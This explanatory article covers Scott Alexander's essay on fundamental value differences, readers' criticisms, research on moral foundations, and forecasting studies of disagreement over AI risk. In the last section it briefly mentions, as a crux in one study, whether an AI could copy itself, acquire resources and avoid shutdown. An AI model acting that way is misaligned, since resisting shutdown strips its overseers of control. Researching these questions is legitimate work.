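# Scott Alexander's essay "Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental"

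## The dispute behind the essay and what it argues

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the essay "Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 18 July 2018. It is about the belief that political opponents want such different things that arguing with them is pointless. Alexander thinks people adopt this belief far too quickly. He does not think that everyone wants the same things, although readers often take him to mean that.

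The essay is part of a debate among rationalists, a loose community of bloggers and readers interested in reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. The community grew up around the website LessWrong.

### Facts, values and two views of politics

The debate depends on the fact/value distinction, which separates disagreements about what is true from disagreements about what is good or worth wanting. Alexander illustrates it with foreign aid. Two people may both want to help poor countries, but one thinks aid works while the other thinks it props up corrupt governments and discourages self-reliance. They can stay allies while they look into it, and good enough evidence should resolve their disagreement. If instead one wants to help the world's poor and the other thinks a country should look after only its own citizens, no study of what aid achieves will bring them to agree. They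 have a fundamental value difference, meaning that they want different things for their own sake and would still do so if they agreed on every fact.

Six months before the essay, on 24 January 2018, Alexander had published *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, which contrasts two views of politics. He credited the idea to a commenter on his blog, no_bear_so_low. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine. The state is ill, and its citizens are doctors who disagree about the diagnosis and most need evidence and open debate. Conflict theorists treat politics as a war between blocs with opposed interests. They think debate matters little. An employee can "debate" a raise with the boss, for example, but the outcome depends mainly on how much power each of them has. Alexander leaned towards mistake theory, though less confidently than before, and admitted that he had been treating conflict theorists as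 if they had simply missed an elementary point. Five days later, in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*, he explained that he had deliberately caricatured both camps and that everyone holds some mix of the two views.

Most of the January post is about a clash of interests between a rich elite and the people. Alexander mentions only briefly a "hard" conflict theory, in which politics is a clash between different but comprehensible worldviews. For example, one side might want to end poverty by spreading industrial civilisation, while the other wants to preserve traditional cultures. The July essay takes up this possibility, that people fight because they value different things. Years later, in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander returned to the clash of interests and argued that material self-interest explains little of politics and that people mostly support positions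 that make them feel good about themselves.

### The two texts Alexander answers

One of Alexander's targets is a post about conservatives as "moral mutants" by Ozy, who writes the blog Thing of Things. Alexander says he edited the post liberally when quoting it, so his version conveys Ozy's position but not Ozy's exact wording. In that version, Ozy grants that conservatives must find Ozy's morality incomprehensible. Ozy in turn sees conservatives as willing to give up justice, equality, happiness and an end to suffering for the sake of unjust authority, the undeserving rich and the policing of other people's sex lives. Ozy thinks compromise is possible, since open war would be unpleasant for everyone, but denies that conservatives as a group are pursuing Ozy's goals by other means. Ozy takes the psychological evidence to show that about half the country is evil by Ozy's standards, and concludes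 that the practical response is to shame these people for expressing their values, indoctrinate their children, and work for a future in which nobody holds those values.

The essay's other target is a comment on the blog's subreddit by a user called GCUPokeItWithAStick. The commenter argues that left and right differ at their core over whether one person's interests can matter intrinsically more than another's. In the commenter's view, anyone who thinks they can is a rightist in the relevant sense, holds an indefensible position, and might as well give up looking for moral truth.

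Both texts contain two ideas that are easy to mistake for one. The first is that people's values differ deeply, and the second is that this difference divides the political camps. Alexander attacks the combination more than either idea alone.

### The argument

Alexander begins by accepting the fact/value distinction and conceding that changing someone's values is confusing and may be impossible. He objects to the picture of a person behind the two texts. He suggests that rationalists may be especially prone to it because they so often reason with economic models in which an agent, or an AI, has a given goal that generates everything it does. The stock example is a machine that exists to make paperclips, which would lack common ground with a machine that had a different goal. Humans rarely work like this, and people who apply the model to politics will expect two clean camps when there are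 actually many differences, large and small, that cut across each other.

He then takes what looks like the hardest case, the hijackers of 11 September 2001, which he borrows from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Alexander argues that the hijackers need not have had alien values, because someone with his own values might do the same if he held different beliefs about the world. Such a person might believe that Wahhabi Islam is literally true, that it encodes a uniquely beneficial way of life, and that Western sin is destroying it. He might also believe that restraint and cooperation don't work, and that a spectacular enough attack would make people around the world rise up against their oppressors. Someone who believed all this might sacrifice himself for the greater good.

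Alexander counts every item on this list as a factual belief, or "sort of" one. That is generous, because whether a way of life is beneficial depends partly on what one counts as a benefit, so the list already contains a value judgment. But his argument doesn't require the list to be purely factual, because he never claims that the hijackers shared his values. He says he has no idea. Perhaps they thought American lives worthless, or believed that God's name excuses anything. He argues that nobody can infer a person's ultimate values from their conduct, and that people who try usually err towards seeing monsters.

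This passage is nearly the only part of the essay that fits the common summary of it, that value disputes are really factual disputes. Alexander calls the case "too easy" and moves on to living people, who can report what they value. He has heard isolationists insist that keeping money at home is a basic principle for them, not a consequence of thinking that foreigners would waste it, and cosmopolitans insist that foreigners deserve exactly the same treatment as fellow citizens. He replies that almost nobody, himself included, follows such a principle to its conclusion, not that one group has its facts wrong.

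For instance, a consistent cosmopolitan should want to move most of the budget of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to clinics in Africa, where a dollar buys far more health. Alexander has never heard a cosmopolitan seriously propose this. If some keep quiet only because the plan could never pass, then they disagree with nearly all of their friends as well as with conservatives. Nativists are inconsistent too. Some of them give money after foreign disasters, and when the US government sent help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami, Alexander heard no one say that the money should be spent at home. This evidence is limited to the people Alexander knows and what he happened not to hear, so it can't show how rare consistent people are. It does illustrate the familiar observation that people's stated principles are a poor guide to what they will support.

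Alexander argues that the policies people will actually support fall along a bell curve. A tiny number of people at one end oppose all government spending abroad unless it helps citizens at home. Next to them are people who say the same but would rescue tsunami victims. The largest group, in the middle, wants roughly the current level of aid, so long as it goes to "sufficiently photogenic children". Further along are the people he is arguing with, who tend to want somewhat more aid and open borders, and at the far end another handful would send the Medicaid budget to Africa. He then asks how far someone's position must be from another person's before the two are enemies who can't debate and must crush each other. If any difference is enough, everyone is an enemy, because the curve is continuous. This is a good argument against a natural border between Us and Them, but a weaker one against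 the idea that the two ends are far apart, since they can be far apart on a continuous curve.

Alexander uses two imaginary men to explain how people who are very alike can come to describe themselves as opposites. Both care more about their wives than about strangers, and both give a token amount to help the poor in Africa. Each then tries to state the principle behind his conduct, but his devotion to his wife and his donation point in different directions. Person A treats his devotion as noise, extrapolates from the donation, and concludes that we must help all people equally. Person B treats the donation as noise, extrapolates from his marriage, and concludes that we must care most about those closest to us. Their principles look irreconcilable, even though they behave identically and need not disagree about a single fact. If they now declare each other enemies, they are fighting over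 the words they use to describe the same mixture of feelings.

The example makes its point partly because it is set up so that A and B behave identically and can differ only in their words. Outside the example, as the bell curve implies, people who call themselves cosmopolitans tend to want more aid than people who call themselves nativists. Alexander accepts that adopting a principle will affect what a person does later. He thinks this effect is small, "the tail wagging the dog", but he doesn't measure it.

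He also accepts that a gradual difference of values is still a difference of values, so the common summary is wrong here too. He claims that the nativist and the cosmopolitan each have at least a little of the other's instinct and suppress it to protect their principle. The nativist fears that if he admits to caring about foreigners, someone will tell him to stop volunteering at his community centre while Ethiopians are starving, while the cosmopolitan fears that admitting to a preference for his own people would justify contempt for everyone else. Alexander contrasts this with Moral Foundations Theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues argue that moral judgment rests on several intuitions that liberals and conservatives weight differently. If both people have both instincts, each can feel the pull of the other's appeals, and argument might persuade them.

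Alexander uses party politics as evidence that the suppressed instincts exist. When the US national government opposed gay marriage, conservatives wanted the matter decided federally and liberals defended states' rights. When the government came to support it, the two sides swapped. He sees the same thing in polling on immigration, where supporters of both parties had moved a long way within about a decade. He thinks they had both pro-immigrant and anti-immigrant instincts all along and voiced the other set when it became mildly convenient, not because a philosophy class had changed their minds. He also argues that refusing to switch doesn't show a deeper principle. A liberal who decided in 1995 that states' rights were good, and held to that forever against her own side's interest, would be admirably consistent, but her conviction would have come from which side the government happened to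 be on that year. He extends the point to the hijackers. One of them might say that he placed no value at all on American lives and still feel the impulse to push an American child out of the way of a falling anvil.

Some differences remain after all this. Alexander is sure of one, with a former girlfriend who agreed with him on about 99 per cent of political and social questions. She took it as axiomatic that creating extra happy people is morally good, perhaps even a duty, while he took it as equally axiomatic that it isn't. Her view can lead towards the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller population of very happy ones. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times, and although they came to understand each other a little better and agreed that the problem was hard, their positions got no closer.

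His other example is biodiversity. Alexander likes nature and wants it preserved, but he would accept the extinction of half of all species in return for something useful, if the losses were obscure snails, sponges and squirrels indistinguishable from other squirrels. He would also let all the large charismatic animals live only in zoos in exchange for plenty of beautiful forest. Other environmentalists find this horrifying, including some who agree with him on every political issue that people actually debate. No missing fact would settle either case, and he calls these probably real fundamental value differences. He finds it striking that he is sure he has one with a person he was close to but isn't sure he has any with the hijackers.

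Ozy's programme of shaming and indoctrination assumes that one great divide separates people, so that victory would bring peace. Alexander argues that the winners would find value differences among themselves, fight over those, and then find more among the survivors, so the fights would never end and nobody would win. He instead recommends "asymmetric weapons", his name for methods such as reasoned argument that favour whoever is right over whoever is strong. He accepts that some conflict would remain, because the aid budget has to be some particular number and people with incompatible principles will have to fight over it. But he concludes that if everyone has weak and changeable differences with everyone else, plus a few deep ones that don't follow party lines, then people "had damn well better learn to coexist".

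### The ladder

Alexander tested this position the next day in a dialogue, *The Whole City Is Center*. Sophisticus wants to punish criminals only as much as deterrence requires, and Simplicio doubts that this makes him different from people who simply believe in punishment. Sophisticus would still punish a wife-beater who took a magically unbreakable vow never to do it again, because the sentence also deters others and keeps the threat credible. He therefore recommends the same thing as a believer in just deserts. But Sophisticus says he has met people who openly want criminals to suffer whether or not it prevents crime. If God told them exactly how much punishment deterrence required, they would add a little more. Simplicio then concedes that fundamental value differences sometimes exist.

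Simplicio falls back on arguing that even this difference is not alien. Chimpanzees also need to discourage cheats, and because their brains can't handle game theory, they evolved an urge to punish. That urge sometimes overshoots, as does the love of children when it extends to kittens, and nobody has a principled rule for deciding which overshoots to keep. Each person decides by seeking reflective equilibrium, the moral views one would hold after learning the relevant facts, thinking calmly and making one's beliefs consistent. (Ozy later asked whether everyone's would converge, in *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium*.) Sophisticus then accuses Simplicio of cheating by reserving the term "value difference" for a perfect example that doesn't exist, a robot that maximises paperclips facing a robot that minimises them. This objection to the July essay's title is fair.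 Simplicio leaves to wash his toaster, and Alexander lets the objection stand for some time before Simplicio returns with an answer about the misleading connotations of words.

The sequel of 24 July, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, turns the point about evolution into a general theory. People have to solve hard problems of living together, but few can do the calculations, so they rely on heuristics, rough rules that come from instinct or culture. These can harden in stages. A person may reason from an explicit model of the problem, or may just have an emotion that pushes in about the right direction. The emotion can be so compelling that people reify it, treating it as the perception of some real essence in the world. Finally, they may endorse the value that the essence implies, even where it no longer serves the original purpose. The table sets out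 the stages for punishment beside those Alexander gives for his own side's morality.

| Rung | Punishment | Helping others |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | Work out how best to deter antisocial behaviour | Helping others brings help in return and raises one's status |
| Emotional experience | Anger at being wronged | Empathy, horror at suffering |
| Reified essence | Justice: an unavenged crime leaves the world out of balance | "Utility" |
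| Endorsed value | Wrongdoers must suffer, whether or not that prevents crime | Utilitarianism: maximising utility is the highest good |

On this theory, value differences arise because people stop at different rungs. The person who calculates deterrence and the person who demands retribution are responding to the same problem, and most people, including Alexander, have some feeling for both responses. After learning that his great-grandmother, a kind woman, had demanded the death penalty for her husband's murderers, he tried to imagine crimes so terrible that he would want the criminal to suffer more than deterrence required. He succeeded, and he does not entirely reject the feeling.

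In the right-hand column, Alexander concedes that a utilitarian who cares about strangers on another continent, or about the suffering of wild animals, has taken a heuristic for getting along with neighbours as far from its original use as the retributivist has taken anger. Without this important concession, people like Alexander could use the ladder to regard themselves as the ones who calculate while everyone else obeys leftover instincts. But he sees that it weakens his argument, because if one person has turned utility into an ultimate value and another has done the same with punishment, the story of fundamental differences "starts to sound more appealing again".

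He tries to resolve this by asking why people stop at different rungs. He thinks that education and intelligence make explicit models more attractive, while close contact with a problem makes the heuristic more compelling, as the murder did for his great-grandmother. So does caring a great deal about what the heuristic protects. These influences also affect factual beliefs. A victim of crime is likely both to feel that criminals deserve to suffer and to overestimate how well harsh sentences deter. Many people therefore move between rungs, and any political bloc will contain people on several of them. Supporters of tough sentencing include some who only want less crime and some who want retribution, and their opponents include some who doubt that long sentences work and some who regard prison as torture whatever it achieves. Debate breaks down when each side portrays itself as practical and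 its opponents as metaphysicians.

Explaining how someone came to hold a value makes the value easier to understand, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. A commenter called Fluffy Buffalo made this point in the comments on the sequel. The ladder depends on everyone sharing the aim at its foot, and Fluffy Buffalo proposed testing that assumption by imagining that a communist's or a devout Catholic's utopia already exists and works exactly as advertised, then asking whether you would want to live in it. This removes the usual factual disputes about means, and plenty of people would still refuse. Another commenter, Aapje, answered that utopias presuppose people quite unlike real ones, so the question is like asking whether you would enjoy being a cow. Fluffy Buffalo agreed, but replied that if living happily in the communist's utopia would mean becoming someone whose aims you now reject,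 that is a fundamental value difference.

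## Critics, surveys and experiments on political values

Most of the reaction to Alexander's essay came in 704 comments on his blog, and a few people wrote posts elsewhere. Nearly all of these critics are pseudonymous and none ran a study, but they raised objections that surveys and experiments can help test. Some think Alexander concedes too much to value differences, others think he concedes too little, and a few doubt that it matters much whether a dispute is about facts or values.

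### Values as lists of factual conditions

*Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, a post on the blog Mistakes Were Made, argues that Alexander concedes too much. Alexander places a nativist who supports disaster relief partway along a continuous scale. The blogger suggests that this nativist has a long list of conditions for supporting aid, most of which other people would accept. For example, the aid must reach people without corruption, the money must have no better use at home, and the spending must not destroy trust in the government. On this view, the nativist and the cosmopolitan share the list and disagree only about which conditions are met, so the way to persuade the nativist is to show him studies of how aid works.

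The blogger's main evidence is a pair of polls from shortly before Donald Trump struck Iran. YouGov found 23 per cent of Republicans in favour of a strike, while CNN found only 27 per cent opposed. CNN's question included a condition, and the blogger concludes that most Republicans were happy to attack, but only if Iran was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

These numbers are closer than they look, because one is the share of supporters and the other is the share of opponents. If 23 per cent of Republicans were in favour, 27 per cent were opposed and half were unsure, both figures could come from a single question with no condition. The size of the gap depends on how many people in each poll had no opinion. Even a real gap might come from differences in sampling, timing or other wording. A proper test would randomly assign respondents in one survey to one of the two versions of the question.

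The blogger also cites a Washington Post poll that asked people how closely they had followed the news, and thinks its results support the same conclusion, because the coverage tended to suggest that Iran was close to a bomb. But people who follow the news closely differ from other people in many ways. On the blogger's reading, 47 per cent opposed a strike no matter what. The blogger guesses that they expected it to achieve little, feared another Iraq, or distrusted the claims about a bomb. That may well be true, but one can always think of a factual belief that would explain a person's position.

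"If Iran is building a bomb, we should attack" is also on the list, but a pacifist can accept that Iran is building a bomb and still refuse to attack. Two people have the same values only if they agree on what should be done when the factual conditions are met. The polls can't show such agreement because they don't compare people who believe the same facts.

One of Alexander's readers, RavenclawPrefect, described a better test in the comments on *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*. People often raise factual objections to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. RavenclawPrefect suspects that many of them wouldn't donate anything even if the facts were as inconvenient for them as possible. Another commenter, caryatis, roughly fit this description. Caryatis understood the argument for giving to a malaria charity over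 the local opera, but put their own interests first, then those of people close to them, and hardly cared about strangers. They would give to neither cause until they had met every financial goal and secured a legacy for their children, and a study of corruption in foreign aid wouldn't change this.

Alexander partly sees the difficulty that if everyone shares the list, effective altruists should have persuaded everyone with their studies. He blames bias. People check the list once against their view of the world, declare themselves nativists or cosmopolitans, and then avoid checking again because changing their minds would be socially and mentally difficult. But he admits that a settled preference for not reconsidering starts to look like a value.

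A reader of the post offered a different account based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, the view that there are several real values which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. On Iran, for example, a dislike of war conflicts with a wish to keep nuclear weapons from hostile states. This reader also doubted that people run through lists at all. He had become a Zionist at about eleven, while growing up in Russia, because many of the liberals he admired were Jewish, and he found his reasons for it much later.

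Psychologists have a more systematic version of the blogger's idea. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. Jung and Clifford (2025) point out in *Varieties of Values* that this turns differences in moral values into differences in what people perceive as harmful. Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues later argued that left and right both want to protect victims but make different assumptions about who is most vulnerable. In their account, liberals draw a sharper contrast between vulnerable marginalised groups and invulnerable powerful ones, while conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly spread.

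This is more promising than the Iran polls, because it measures the assumption supposed to explain the disagreement. But a correlation between assumptions about vulnerability and moral judgments can't show which came first, since people may pick a side and then see it as vulnerable. Also, not all of these assumptions are plainly factual. For example, whether a foetus can be a victim depends partly on what gives something moral standing. In the essay's comments, Civilis put the question of when human life begins in a third category, "ideals", which are neither values in themselves nor things anyone can establish as fact.

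### Differences that facts would not remove

Fluffy Buffalo proposed imagining that your opponents' utopia exists and works as advertised. This is useful because it assumes all their factual claims about means are true. If someone still wouldn't want to live there, the list of conditions can't explain their disagreement. The thought experiment doesn't show how many people are in this position, or whether they fall into two political camps.

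A commenter called zima attacked the bell curve more directly, arguing that a difference of degree can be so large that it might as well be a difference in kind. Zima counts foreigners and Americans equally and could compromise with someone who thinks a foreigner matters half as much, but thinks many people put the figure at 1 per cent or less. Someone who counts a foreigner at half would give up a benefit to one American to provide the same benefit to three foreigners, while someone at 1 per cent would require more than a hundred. These two people are on the same continuous scale but would disagree about almost every policy that trades one group's interests against the other's.

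The arithmetic is right, but zima gets the 1 per cent from what people support, such as immigration restrictions that might raise American workers' wages by 1 per cent but would cut those of would-be immigrants by 90 per cent. People who support the restrictions may not believe those numbers. Zima is inferring ultimate values from conduct, which Alexander warns against. Zima has a better point about Alexander's Medicaid example. A person can believe that everyone has equal moral worth and also reject redistribution, so someone who doesn't demand clinics in Africa needn't be inconsistent.

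Other readers asked what happens if opinion has two peaks instead of one. Bugmaster thought that if it does, and if moral judgments come from innate instincts, debate is useless and only indoctrination and warfare remain. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about instincts, because two parties that each tell their supporters what to think could also produce two peaks.

The best-known evidence for deep differences between left and right comes from Moral Foundations Theory. Its usual version has five foundations. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity) bind people into groups. Studies typically find that liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. Ozy's post about moral mutants responded to a paper in this tradition, "Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations".

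The phrase "different sets" overstates Haidt's finding. In the comments, J Mann pointed out that liberals also say loyalty, authority and purity matter, only less than conservatives do. J Mann added that in many of Haidt's results, moderate liberals, centrists and moderate conservatives are close together, and much of the contrast comes from the extremes. This fits Alexander's claim that most people have some of each instinct.

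J Mann also noticed that asking people whether authority is relevant to right and wrong doesn't show whether they value it for its own sake. Another commenter, Conrad Honcho, defended loyalty, authority and purity as old safeguards that still work even when nobody remembers the dangers they guard against. Mark V Anderson replied that this makes them means to an end, and that if other conservatives think the same way, the whole argument is about facts. Jung and Clifford report a similar point by Schein and Gray about the left, that some liberals may endorse authority for practical reasons without treating it as a moral matter. A questionnaire could therefore record a value difference between people who want the same things, or miss a real one.

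Even Ozy found some use for purity, a moral foundation generally associated with conservatives. Liberals usually say that sex with animals is wrong because animals can't consent. Ozy pointed out in the comments that pig farmers sexually stimulate boars to collect semen, and few people boycott pork over it. Ozy concluded that the taboo rests on purity.

Jung and Clifford tested which value differences people care about by asking a probability-based sample of Americans how far they saw each of 21 values as a moral matter. The values came from three systems: the moral foundations, a set of political values such as equality and limited government, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which run from pleasure and achievement to tradition and benevolence. Cooperative values associated with liberals, such as care and benevolence, were moralised most, followed by cooperative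 values associated with conservatives, such as authority and tradition. Self-focused values, such as achievement and stimulation, were moralised least, and political values mostly fell in between.

The survey also contained a preregistered conjoint experiment, in which respondents judged imaginary people whose traits the researchers varied at random. Disagreement over values strongly affected how much respondents disliked these people and wanted to keep their distance, and the effects were much larger for highly moralised values. The random variation makes this good evidence about how people react to a disagreement. But respondents were reacting to descriptions of values, and Alexander complains that people like his two husbands fall out over such descriptions while behaving identically. The experiment can't distinguish a deep difference from a superficial one that people take very seriously.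 It does suggest that he was too quick to treat the words as unimportant, since they can turn people against each other whether or not the underlying difference is deep.

### Factual beliefs that do not move

Alexander counts the hijackers' religious beliefs as factual. Several readers agreed but asked what this classification achieves. Ketil proposed a spectrum. At one end are facts that anyone can look up, such as how many immigrants arrived last year. In the middle are difficult questions, such as whether wealth accumulates because capital pays more than work. At the far end are articles of faith, such as the belief that God wants the wicked punished, which Ketil thought were closer to values because people have no way to reach agreement on them. BlindKungFuMaster added that if you write your values in a book, you can restate them as the factual belief that the book is true.

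Another commenter, beleester, compared such beliefs to conspiracy theories. Conspiracy theorists accept the same visible events as everyone else but explain them by something hidden, and they see new evidence only as a sign of how powerful the conspirators are. Beleester thought ordinary political narratives often work the same way.

Disagreements about facts and values are hard to separate in the case of eternal punishment in hell. EGI found it incomprehensible that anyone could consider endless suffering a just punishment for finite crimes. A commenter called veeloxtrox answered that an offence against a perfect God is infinitely bad. Whether God exists is a question of fact, but EGI's objection would still apply if he does, because it is about whether such a God would be good. Bugmaster doubted that many American Christians really believe in this kind of hell, and thought most of them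 expect it to contain Hitler and Stalin but not their Hindu neighbours. If Bugmaster is right, the difference in values is smaller than it appears from the stated doctrine, as Alexander would expect.

In his follow-up on Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives an example of how a feeling can produce a factual belief. He imagines having to eat food with HIV-infected blood on it. He believes this would almost always be safe, but his revulsion is stronger than his wish to be right about facts. If he had to either eat the blood or invent a plausible false reason why the experts were wrong, he would invent the reason. He prefers to admit that he is being silly, but he thinks this is a hard skill and that whole communities form to research justifications for a feeling they share, so someone who refutes one justification should expect to hear another.

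This is a serious objection to Alexander's foreign-aid example, because two people can settle whether aid works only if their beliefs about it respond to evidence. It is a much weaker objection to his later arguments, which don't require value disputes to be factual. And if a dispute about facts can be hopeless, then showing that a dispute is about values doesn't prove that it is hopeless. Some apparent values also seem to change quite quickly.

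### Whether politics shapes values

Immigration is Alexander's main example of quick change. He says that half of the liberals who can't understand opposition to immigration were anti-immigrant ten years earlier, and that the Republican Party was 50% friendlier to immigrants in 2002 than in 2010. He uses a poll question about immigrants' hard work and talents, which he admits is a factual matter, but he expects that other questions would give similar results.

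Two readers, jonm and John Schilling, objected that the polls don't follow the same people. Between 1994 and 2017 some Democrats died, some children grew up to become Democrats, and other people changed parties. If a party has 50 supporters of immigration and 50 opponents, and 25 supporters from the other party replace 25 of the opponents, support rises from 50 to 75 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Schilling thought something like this had happened when immigration became a live issue and drew many former Democrats to the Republicans.

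HeelBearCub accepted that such sorting had been important for decades but didn't think it could explain the movement after about 2005. President George W. Bush had made immigration reform part of his platform, and his own party defeated it. After that, Republicans knew that a good Republican opposed "amnesty", and Democrats learned the opposite. People answer pollsters as members of their party. Schilling largely agreed that immigration questions had become tests of loyalty.

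If HeelBearCub is right, politics changes what people tell pollsters, as Alexander says. But the polls are then poor evidence for his claim that people had both pro-immigrant and anti-immigrant instincts all along, because someone who is only declaring a loyalty may have neither. Another commenter, gdanning, pointed out that some liberals used to oppose immigration because of a factual belief that it lowered wages, not because they had anything against immigrants. Party averages can't separate these explanations, so researchers would need a panel study, in which they interview the same people repeatedly.

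Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith used panel data in 2019 to test whether people's moral foundations predict their later ideology, as they should if moral intuitions produce political views. They found more consistent evidence that ideology predicts later foundations than the reverse. This weakens the case for treating the foundations as the basis of political views, as Ozy does. But ideology may not cause the foundations, since upbringing or friends could influence both. If a questionnaire measures foundations less reliably than ideology, the foundations will also look less stable and less predictive than they are.

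Other research suggests that the answer depends on which values one means. Jung and Clifford cite evidence that party identity shapes political values, such as equality and limited government. Schwartz's basic values are supposed to come earlier in the causal chain. A study that followed Italians over time found that basic values were related to voting only through political values. This is consistent with people having fairly general priorities and parties influencing how they turn them into positions on government. Alexander's argument looks strongest for those positions and weaker for general priorities like tradition or benevolence, which a change in the party line is less likely to affect.

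### What opponents think of each other

The dispute in the comments over Ozy's post is a small example of misperception. Alexander had quoted Ozy's line about someone rejoicing at denying a person a fair trial. Deiseach, a conservative Catholic, was furious because she thought it described conservatives. Ozy explained that the line was meant as sympathy. Ozy and conservatives both value fairness, and Ozy was imagining how a pure utilitarian would look to Ozy to understand how Ozy looks to conservatives. Alexander removed the line, although Ozy said the essay had represented the post very fairly.

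David Friedman then asked whether it would be right to plant evidence against a murderer you had personally seen commit the crime. Ozy said that in real life one should never do this. Deiseach had already said that police who fake evidence against suspects they "know" are guilty should be punished. Matt M, who had been arguing against Ozy on behalf of the right, said he would plant the evidence if God guaranteed the suspect's guilt and it wouldn't affect how other police behaved. Mark V Anderson said he would do it in private life if he was sure of the guilt and of getting away with it, and didn't think this made him either liberal or conservative. Ozy and Deiseach, who had been angriest with each other, agreed about fair trials, and the two who disagreed with them hadn't looked like a separate camp until Friedman asked. This is what Alexander's theory predicts, though one comment thread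 is weak evidence for it.

Curtis Puryear and colleagues studied misperception on a larger scale in 2024. They found that Democrats and Republicans both overestimate how many of their opponents approve of blatant moral wrongs, such as embezzlement and child pornography. Learning that even one opponent condemned such things made people more willing to work with the other side and less inclined to dehumanise it. These findings count against the crudest view of opponents as moral mutants, and suggest that the view itself contributes to hostility between the parties. But the researchers chose wrongs that almost everyone condemns, so the study doesn't show how far apart people are on abortion, immigration or punishment. It also doesn't address Ozy's charge that conservatives give up equality and happiness for things that aren't worth it. Someone could believe that about their opponents while correctly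 believing that they oppose embezzlement and child pornography.

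## Whether disagreements about AI risk are about facts or values

People disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone, but hardly anyone in the argument wants that to happen. Debate should therefore have a good chance of resolving the disagreement. If Alexander's foreign-aid example is a good model, people who share a goal can look into the facts together until they agree. Researchers have tried almost exactly this with AI risk.

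### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction), especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. Alexander suggested that they hadn't had enough time, since many of them had probably never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before and they had a dozen other questions to discuss.

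The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with AI as the only topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" specialists spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

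Participants in both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or the world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

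The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change their views, and focused mainly on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

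The researchers give an example that helps explain why the number is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of some alarming discovery. The discovery would raise her estimate to about 3.4 per cent, which is more than triple but still far below 20 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also point out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have one question whose answer would bring them together, because if they had one they would already disagree less.

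Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

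Much of this disagreement came from the groups' different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. How far to trust a long argument is not a question of values, but it is also hard to settle with evidence about AI.

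Over a longer period the groups were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or push human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about when AI would cause such harm. Some sceptics also found their own estimates alarming. One said that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

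This study can't show that values are unimportant in disputes about AI, because the institute recruited people for their disagreement about a probability and then asked them for probabilities. Someone who would welcome the end of humanity and someone who would do anything to prevent it could both answer "20 per cent". It does show that a disagreement about forecasts can survive two months of serious, good-faith argument. Events haven't yet shown which side is right, either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall.

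### Sorting the premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, gave values more chance to come up. They studied nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two or three hours. They used language models to break down what each guest said about the effects of AI into conclusions and supporting premises. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluative premises, which say what is desirable.

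The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by different speakers. Where the two conclusions were incompatible, the models looked for the points where the reasoning diverged and classified each divergence as root or derivative. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled something else, and root otherwise.

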